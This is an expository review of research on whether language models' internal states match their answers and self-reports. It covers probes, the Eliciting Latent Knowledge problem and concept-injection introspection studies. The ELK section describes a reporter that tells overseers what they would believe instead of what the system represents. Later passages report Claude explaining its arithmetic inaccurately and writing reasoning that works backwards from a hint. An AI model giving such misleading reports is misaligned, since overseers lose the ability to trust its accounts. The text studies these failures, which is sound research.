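Several earlier studies had reported that language models contain correct answers they do not give. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to detect wrong answers. The probes were most accurate on the words that gave the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, the probe for one model had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best measure based on the model's output. The probes sometimes identified the right answer to a question that the model usually got wrong. But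 they often failed to transfer between tasks that need different skills, so they probably had not detected a single general state for truth.

Villuri and colleagues question this kind of evidence because it often lacks a comparison with predictions made from the visible answer. In another of their experiments, models wrote their own conclusions. Ten features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.95 for Qwen3-4B, while a probe reached only 0.82. The wrong answers were often fragments, which can be recognised without examining the model. Marking answers by keywords also made the probes look better than they were, because those marks depend partly on how an answer is written. The criticism may have less force for trivia questions, where right and wrong answers, such as the names of two cities, look much alike.

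It also applies only in part to Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They measured a model's knowledge of a fact by pairing right answers with wrong ones and finding the share of pairs in which a scoring method put the right answer higher. They compared a probe with scores taken from the output, including the probability of the answer and the probability that the model would call it true. Across three models and about 1,700 questions, the probe's score was on average 40 per cent higher than the best output score in relative terms (for example, 0.7 compared with 0.5). The difference ranged from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma.

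A badly placed threshold cannot explain this result, because the measure depends only on the order of the scores, and adding the same amount to every score leaves that order unchanged. In 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. But the probe had learned from about 2,000 questions of the same kinds, such as who wrote a certain book, and it may have picked up clues about which answers tend to be right. A classifier given only the question and answer would help show how much of the difference comes from the model's own states.

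### A clinical gap with two different measures

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested Qwen 2.5 7B on medical triage using 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model flagged 65 of the hazards (45.1 per cent) in its responses, while a probe of its internal states separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 98.2 per cent. The researchers describe this as a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions.

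Subtracting the 45.1 per cent hit rate from the AUC of 0.98 is misleading, because only the hit rate depends on a threshold. The model also flagged 40 of the 256 harmless cases. If the evidence in each group of cases follows a bell curve of the same width, these rates give a d′ of 0.89, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.73. The AUCs to compare are therefore 0.98 and 0.73. That gap is still large, and a new threshold would not close it, since even the best one would classify only about two-thirds of each group correctly.

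The researchers' program failed to count some of the hazards the model had flagged, because it searched responses for phrases such as "call your doctor" and overlooked "contact the patient's healthcare provider". An improved version found that the model had flagged 72.9 per cent of hazards.

The probe's task may also have been easy. A single physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A classifier based only on who wrote the text would reach an AUC of 0.83. The probe already scored 0.96 at the first layer, before the model had done most of its processing, so differences in wording probably account for much of its success.

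Basu and colleagues also tried to correct the missed hazards by changing the model's internal states. Their most successful method corrected 19 of 79 misses but reversed 4 of 65 correct detections. Another method amplified activation features associated with hazards but changed no answers. The model does not seem to have relied on those features to write its response, regardless of what the probe detected.

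### Failures that a threshold does not explain

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) describes a failure that depended on the form of the answer. Its 80 questions presented evidence that contradicted common sense, for example about an imaginary world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. In eight models, probes recovered the answer supported by the evidence in at least 96.9 per cent of cases, but the models' yes-or-no answers were correct in only 35 to 52.5 per cent. Rescaling and shifting the output scores barely helped. Yet when one model had to choose between two labelled options, one for each direction of cause and effect, its accuracy rose from 26 to 99 per cent. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the property their probe learned was partly mixed up with the question's format, and that probes trained on one wording transferred poorly to others. These limitations mean the true gap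 between probe and model accuracy may be smaller.

A probe can also have an advantage over the model because it is given more examples of the researchers' categories. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) sorted requests into eight classes according to what they required, such as looking something up or changing a record. Probes identified the class 92.5 to 94.8 per cent of the time, while the models themselves did much worse when asked to name it. But the probes had learned from 1,600 labelled requests, and the models' prompts contained only four examples, too few to illustrate every class.

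A model can also have accurate information about each part of a problem and still answer the whole problem incorrectly. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) showed vision-language models pictures of cards, each describing an item's cost, weight and other properties. The models had to choose three items that stayed within a budget, were compatible with one another and met other conditions. Gemma-3-27B read every fact correctly when it saw the cards one at a time, but with eight cards it chose a valid set only 19.75 per cent of the time. Only one of the 56 possible sets was valid, so guessing would succeed about 2 per cent of the time.

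Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered every question about the individual facts correctly for 362 of 400 full sets of eight cards, yet it found the valid choice in only 5.8 per cent of those 362, so seeing all the cards together was not the main difficulty. Giving the same facts as text raised Gemma-3-27B's success rate only to 33.5 per cent. Dai and colleagues point out that answering a question about one card and choosing a set are separate computations, so a fact that is right in one might still be wrong in the other. If the facts are right in both, the model represents every card correctly but has not worked out the answer, and a better threshold would not recover it.

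The same caution applies to agents that act against their own reports. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied a model moving through a small maze. In three of its failures, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly answered, when asked in a separate run, that the way was blocked. Because the question came in a separate run, the model may not have represented the wall correctly when it chose its move.

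### Reports that people would believe

The researchers in all these studies already had the correct answers. The problem is harder when a system represents something that people cannot check. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, describes this problem. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault that people can watch only through a camera. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens, the system's internal states may represent the theft accurately, but the people watching would think the diamond was safe.

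The task is to train a *reporter*, a component that reads the system's internal states and answers questions about the vault. Training could produce a reporter that translates what those states represent, or one that works out what a person watching the screen would believe:

| What happened | What the screen shows | Translating reporter: is the diamond there? | Reporter that predicts belief | Answer people would reward |
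|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary theft | Empty stand | No | No | No |
| Theft hidden by a photograph | Diamond | No | Yes | Yes |

Suppose training includes 1,000 cases, and in five of them the photograph fools the people grading the answers. The reporter that translates the system's internal states then scores 995, and the one that predicts what people believe scores 1,000. Without those five cases, the translator is no longer penalized for true answers, but both reporters score the same, so training does not favor the translator. Predicting belief could be easier to learn if the system's internal description of the vault is very unlike a human one. The reporter would then repeat people's mistakes even though the internal states it reads are accurate.

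The center offered prizes for solutions in early 2022 and paid for several promising ideas, but none solved the problem in general. Collin Burns and colleagues had some success with a method that needs no labels. It looks for a pattern in the activations that gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation. Like other tests of coherence, it could also pick out what people would believe. Later in 2022 the center began working on a different approach, detecting when an output has arisen in an unusual way. If the diamond appears on the screen for a different reason than it did on trusted occasions, people could treat that as a warning without translating the internal state.

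Training a chatbot on human ratings could likewise teach it to say what people would believe, but this training did not cause Qwen3-0.6B's constant YES answers. Villuri and colleagues tested a version of the model from before this training, and it also answered YES nearly every time, with an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero.

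## Whether systems report their own internal states correctly

In the vault example, someone could in principle open the door and look for the diamond. A question such as "Why did you choose that one?" is about the answerer's own internal state, which is much harder to inspect. Experimenters can still expose wrong answers if they control what really happened.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

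In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces. Each time, the person pointed to the face they found more attractive, and the experimenter handed them that photograph and asked for their reasons. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. People noticed at once in only 13 per cent of these trials, or 26 per cent counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. Psychologists call this failure to notice the swap *choice blindness*.

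In the remaining trials, people explained a choice they had not made. Some mentioned things that only the rejected face had, such as earrings, so these cannot have been the reason for their original choice. Their explanations were about as detailed, emotional and confident as those they gave for real choices. When the experimenters later described a hypothetical study of this kind, 84 per cent of the people who had noticed nothing thought they would spot such a swap.

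Someone who mentions the earrings is wrong about what caused the choice, but may be right about what they like in the face they are now holding. People may also know more about their reasons than a quick question reveals. Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with an interviewer who helped people recall how they had chosen, and these people detected about 80 per cent of the swaps. Choice blindness is therefore good evidence that some fluent, sincere explanations are invented, but not that all of them are.

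Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, found that people often misidentify the causes of their own behaviour. They also asked outside observers to guess the causes, and the observers were as accurate as the people themselves. This comparison tests for *privileged access*, which a person has only if their report draws on something unavailable to an outsider with the same evidence.

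### When a thought about a state is wrong

Perhaps errors of this kind arise only when people remember and explain what they did. *Higher-order theories* of consciousness make a similar error possible within experience itself, because they hold that a mental state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in it. In David Rosenthal's version, the representation is a thought, roughly "I am seeing red", that doesn't seem to the person to be inferred from anything. This thought is usually not conscious itself, and becomes conscious only when the person has a further thought about it, which is how Rosenthal explains introspection. The theory can explain blindsight, as it is usually interpreted, as a visual state that occurs without a thought about it.

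A thought about one's own state can misdescribe its target or have no target at all, a difficulty that Karen Neander raised in 1998. On Rosenthal's theory, the thought determines what the experience is like:

| Visual state | Higher-order thought | What the experience is like |
|---|---|---|
| Red | "I am seeing red" | Seeing red |
| Green | "I am seeing red" | Seeing red |
| None | "I am seeing red" | Seeing red |
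| Red | None | Nothing |

Ned Block's objection, in *The Higher Order Approach to Consciousness Is Defunct* (2011), concerns the third row. According to the theory, the person in that row has an experience just like that of someone who really sees red. Having an experience seems to require being in some conscious state, and the theory says a state is conscious only if the person has a suitable thought about it. But here the visual state does not exist, and the person has no thought about the higher-order thought itself. The theory therefore implies that the person has an experience without being in any conscious state.

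Rosenthal replied in *Exaggerated Reports* (2011) that consciousness is how a person's mental life appears to them. The conscious state is the one the person seems to be in, and it need not exist, just as a person can think about unicorns although none exist. This reply removes the contradiction, but it gives up the natural idea that a conscious state is a real state that a thought makes conscious. Block also asks why a pain that exists only as the content of a thought should matter as much as a real one.

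The second row matters most for reports. If the person says "I'm having an experience of red", Rosenthal's theory implies that the statement is true, even though the thought behind it misdescribes the visual state. If the visual state alone determines what the experience is like, the statement is false.

### A wrong account of mental arithmetic

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a mismatch in Claude 3.5 Haiku that resembles choice blindness. Researchers traced how the model's internal features affected one another as it added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. They found several parallel paths, including one that estimated the total and one that computed the last digit exactly. An estimate in the low or middle 90s and a last digit of 5 are enough to give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its explanation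 was the standard method of carrying the 1.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of adding. If so, it would give the same explanation whatever its internal paths were, and anyone who had learned addition at school could have guessed that explanation. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so it could have missed a carrying step. Even if it did, the explanation would still leave out the paths that the researchers found.

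The same research found something closer to a wrong higher-order state. By default, Claude declines to answer factual questions, but features associated with familiar names can suppress this refusal. If those features become active for a name the model recognises but has no other information about, it may invent an answer. Artificially activating them made the model consistently claim that "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name, plays chess.

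If the features mean *I know about this person*, they misrepresented the model's knowledge. If they mean *this name is familiar*, they were accurate in the natural cases, and the mistake was to treat familiarity as knowledge. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, notes that this mechanism seems to work separately from the ones that retrieve facts, so the model may not be examining its knowledge.

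Correct self-reports can also come from information in the input rather than from access to internal states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined a study in which models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' activations. Simple classifiers with access only to the input did at least as well as the models. When the labels no longer matched anything in the meaning of the text, the models did little better than if they had always chosen the more common label.

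*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) concludes from a set of tests that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they tend to respond. But a model could know how it tends to respond without monitoring any current state. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that accurate answers alone often cannot establish introspection, and that researchers need evidence about the process that produces those answers.

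### Putting a concept into the activations

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, therefore changed the models' internal states directly, using *concept injection*. To find a vector for "bread", he recorded a layer's activations at the end of the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added this vector to the same layer while the model was doing something else:

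new activation = old activation + strength × concept vector

If a layer had two units, with activations of (3, 1) for bread and (1, 2) on average, the concept vector would be the difference, (2, −1). Adding this vector at a strength of 2 would change the layer's activations by (4, −2).

Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what the thought was about. He used the same wording with and without an injection. He counted a trial as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept.

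Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. The standard versions of the Claude models gave no false positives in 100 control trials. A true false-positive rate of 3 per cent would produce that result only about one time in 20.

The other 80 per cent include some strange failures. After an injection of "ocean", the model once denied detecting anything and then added that the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections could take over the whole answer. For example, after an injection of "vegetables", the model said that fruit and vegetables were good for it. Random vectors worked less well than concepts, leading the model to report an injection in only 9 of 100 trials even at a much higher strength.

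Lindsey sets four criteria for *introspective awareness*:

- **Accuracy:** the model's description of its state is true.
- **Grounding:** the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- **Internality:** this influence does not pass through text the model has already written.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model registers a fact about its state and does not merely put the state into words.

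The last criterion rules out a model that completes "I am thinking about" with "love" only because an injection made that word likely. A yes-or-no question is harder to answer this way, because the concept of love does not itself make "yes" more likely. Lindsey acknowledges that such answers are only indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation.

Another of his experiments is almost choice blindness in reverse. He replaced the model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. It was more likely to accept the word as its own if he had injected the concept of bread into its activations before the word appeared, but not if he injected it afterwards. The model's account of its intentions therefore depended on its earlier activations, but he had altered those, so the account was wrong. The model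 also made up reasons why bread had come to mind.

### Noticing something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layers, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54 per cent of coherent trials and Llama 3.1 405B in 32 per cent. Neither gave a false positive. But Qwen named the right concept at most 14 per cent of the time and Llama at most 13 per cent.

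When Qwen named a wrong concept, it was "apple" 75 per cent of the time. Wrong guesses usually appeared about 12 words into the answer and correct ones later. If the injection stopped before the answer began, the model reported an injection about as often as when it continued, but was much less likely to mention the right word. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models can detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. Continued injection sometimes causes the right word to appear in the answer. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view of people, in which a real signal comes with an invented account of its content.

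Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found more information about content in another Qwen model. They stopped the injection before asking the question, so any effect had to come from the model's stored record of earlier text. They measured how well the model's internal scores for nine concepts matched the one they had injected. With a suitable prompt, the scores carried 1.05 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17. Lederman and Mahowald reply that such traces can persist without the model recognising them as a change in its own state.

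This model usually denied the injection. Intermediate layers carried a strong signal for "yes", but the last few layers weakened it, so some denials may resemble those of people with a high threshold for saying they noticed something. When the researchers added a document explaining how a model might detect an injection, the probability of "yes" after an injection rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while the false-positive rate rose only from 0.2 to 0.8 per cent. The same document made Llama-3.3-70B less accurate.

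Injection might also make models more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, test for this with questions such as whether the moon is made of green cheese. Lindsey found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions, but Lederman and Mahowald used questions closer to the original. With an injection in one of its best layers, Qwen answered "yes" 29 per cent of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands. It also answered "yes" in 16 per cent of coherent trials when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than it gave either of these answers, so there was probably a real effect as well as a bias. With injections at many other layers, it was just as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself, which suggests that bias explains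 much of the result there.

### Whether the report depends on the right thing

In *causal bypassing*, an intervention produces a correct report without the report depending on the state it describes. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) gives the example of training a model to take risks. The training might separately teach the model to say "I am risk-seeking", which it would keep saying even if its preferences changed.

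The researchers consider naming the injected concept weak evidence that a model can report its internal states, because a "bread" vector makes the model more likely to say "bread" anyway. They consider detecting the injection better evidence, because nothing about bread suggests the idea of an injection. They later added a note that detection might have the same problem.

A report can also depend on the altered state without the model monitoring itself. Singh and colleagues describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule's reports would depend on the right state and might be accurate, but it contains no representation of that state. They add that every answer a language model gives depends on its activations, yet nobody thinks a model is introspecting when it labels a film review as positive.

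To find out what the reports track, they added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some topic but the researchers injected nothing:

| Trial | Researchers change the activations | State is unusual | Answer if the report tracks injections | Answer if it tracks anything unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | No | No | No |
| Injection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
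| "Obsessed" prompt | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B both reproduced Lindsey's result on the first two kinds of trial, but often reported an injection in the third. When the researchers let them answer that the prompt was responsible, they still could not reliably distinguish an injection from an effect of the prompt.

These results suggest that the models had some information about an unusual state but misidentified its source. On a teleosemantic theory, the underlying signal could hardly mean *someone injected a concept*, since that never happened in training. It might mean *this doesn't fit the context*. The signal would then be accurate in the third row, and the model's mistake would be to report an injection.

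Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* that detecting an anomaly counts as introspective access, rather than an alternative to it, if the change is internal and the report depends on that change without merely translating it into words. This is reasonable under Lindsey's functional definition. Singh and colleagues set a stricter requirement, that one state represent another, and they say that even success in their own test would not establish this.

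### The machinery behind the reports

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, studied how Gemma3-27B detects injected concepts. They found "gate" features that promote the answer "no" by default, and earlier features that respond to many different injections and suppress the gates. A single direction that pushes answers towards "yes" could not explain all their results. Under that explanation, if adding the difference between two concept vectors pushes towards "yes", subtracting it should push towards "no". But for 23 per cent of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model reported an injection in both cases.

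Before further training, Gemma was about as likely to report an injection when there was none (42 per cent) as when there was one. In a related set of models, the ability to tell the two cases apart first appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Later training may also hide the ability. Removing a direction associated with refusing requests raised Gemma's detection rate from 11 to 64 per cent and its false-positive rate from 0 to 7 per cent.

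Zou and colleagues injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text, or nowhere, and asked the model which position had changed rather than asking a yes-or-no question. Three smaller models named the right position 44 to 66 per cent of the time on average, while guessing among the positions would be right 10 per cent of the time. One small group of components, the *gate heads*, influenced whether the model reported any change, and another, the *router heads*, influenced which position it named.

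The researchers then ran a model without an injection, but copied in outputs from two runs that had one. The gate heads' output came from a run with an injection at one position, and the router heads' output came from a run with an injection at another. The model named the router heads' position in 38 to 40 per cent of trials, and the gate heads' position in at most 5 per cent. Nothing had changed at either position in these runs, so if the router heads' output means *this position changed*, it falsely represented the model's own activations, and the false report followed from it. The experiment resembles the altered Othello boards, except that here the state is wrong about another internal state.

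The position of an injected vector may be easy to detect, however. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected vectors into one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B. Before any training, when the model's weights were random, a linear probe identified the sentence 37 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by chance. Early in training, the probe was right 98 per cent of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than chance. By the end of pretraining and some further training on text, the model answered correctly 90 per cent of the time.

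An injection therefore leaves a trace that training did not have to create, and a model can learn to report that trace without any general ability to inspect itself. OLMo's success does not contradict the finding that Gemma lacked the ability before further training, because locating a change is a different task from detecting one.

### Written reasoning as a report

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is partly a report on how the model reaches its answer and partly a means of reaching it, since the model uses what it has written. Anthropic found features inside Claude that matched the steps it wrote for an easy problem involving the square root of 0.64. When the problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes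 worked backwards from the hint and wrote steps that would lead there.

Causal bypassing can affect written reasoning too. Morris and Plunkett note that a hint might influence the answer and also cause the model to mention the hint, without either effect depending on the other. The text would then be true, but it would not be a report of the process. Because the location of an injection was so easy to recover in their November 2026 results, Rubin and colleagues warn that a model's success at locating it may not extend to explaining its reasoning faithfully.

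### What a model's statements about its experience can get wrong

The models in Lindsey's experiments often made claims that he could not check. After an injection of "constellations", one described Orion and the Big Dipper appearing "vividly in my processing". The injection caused the answer and the concept was right, but the experiment provides no evidence that anything appeared vividly. When Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 per cent. Only two of the 50 answers showed any sign of awareness of the injected concept.

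*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) provides a clearer case of a grounded report that is wrong. Researchers gave a vision-language model a picture and injected a concept that was not in the picture. They also replaced the model's internal record of the picture with that of a plain grey image, starting at different layers. When the replacement started at an early layer, the model correctly reported the concept as a thought in about a third of trials. When it started at a late layer, the model did so in less than 3 per cent of trials and reported seeing the concept in 69 to 77 per cent. The reports of seeing the concept were grounded in the injected state but misdescribed it as something in the picture.

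Conversely, a state can affect a model's behaviour without affecting its self-reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an injected "pain state" that changed a model's behaviour. Researchers could still detect the state in the activations at the point where the model formed its answer. Yet for every way of asking they tried, the model reported the state at most 2.2 percentage points more often than in matched control trials. When they trained the model to name the state, it did so without error.

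A model's failure to report an internal state is weak evidence that it lacks that state. Training the model to say "pain" when a particular vector is injected would make its reports reliable indicators of that vector. But the trainers could equally have taught it to say "blue", so the reports would not be evidence of whether the vector involves anything like pain.

How much these findings matter for consciousness depends on the theory of consciousness. If experience depends on first-order states, the model that reported seeing the injected concept was wrong about its visual state and may have had no experience. On Rosenthal's theory, a thought of the right kind could determine how things seemed to the model even if it misdescribed the visual state. Lederman and Mahowald take no position on whether their findings are of the right kind for this theory, and Lindsey advises against drawing strong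 conclusions about AI consciousness from his.
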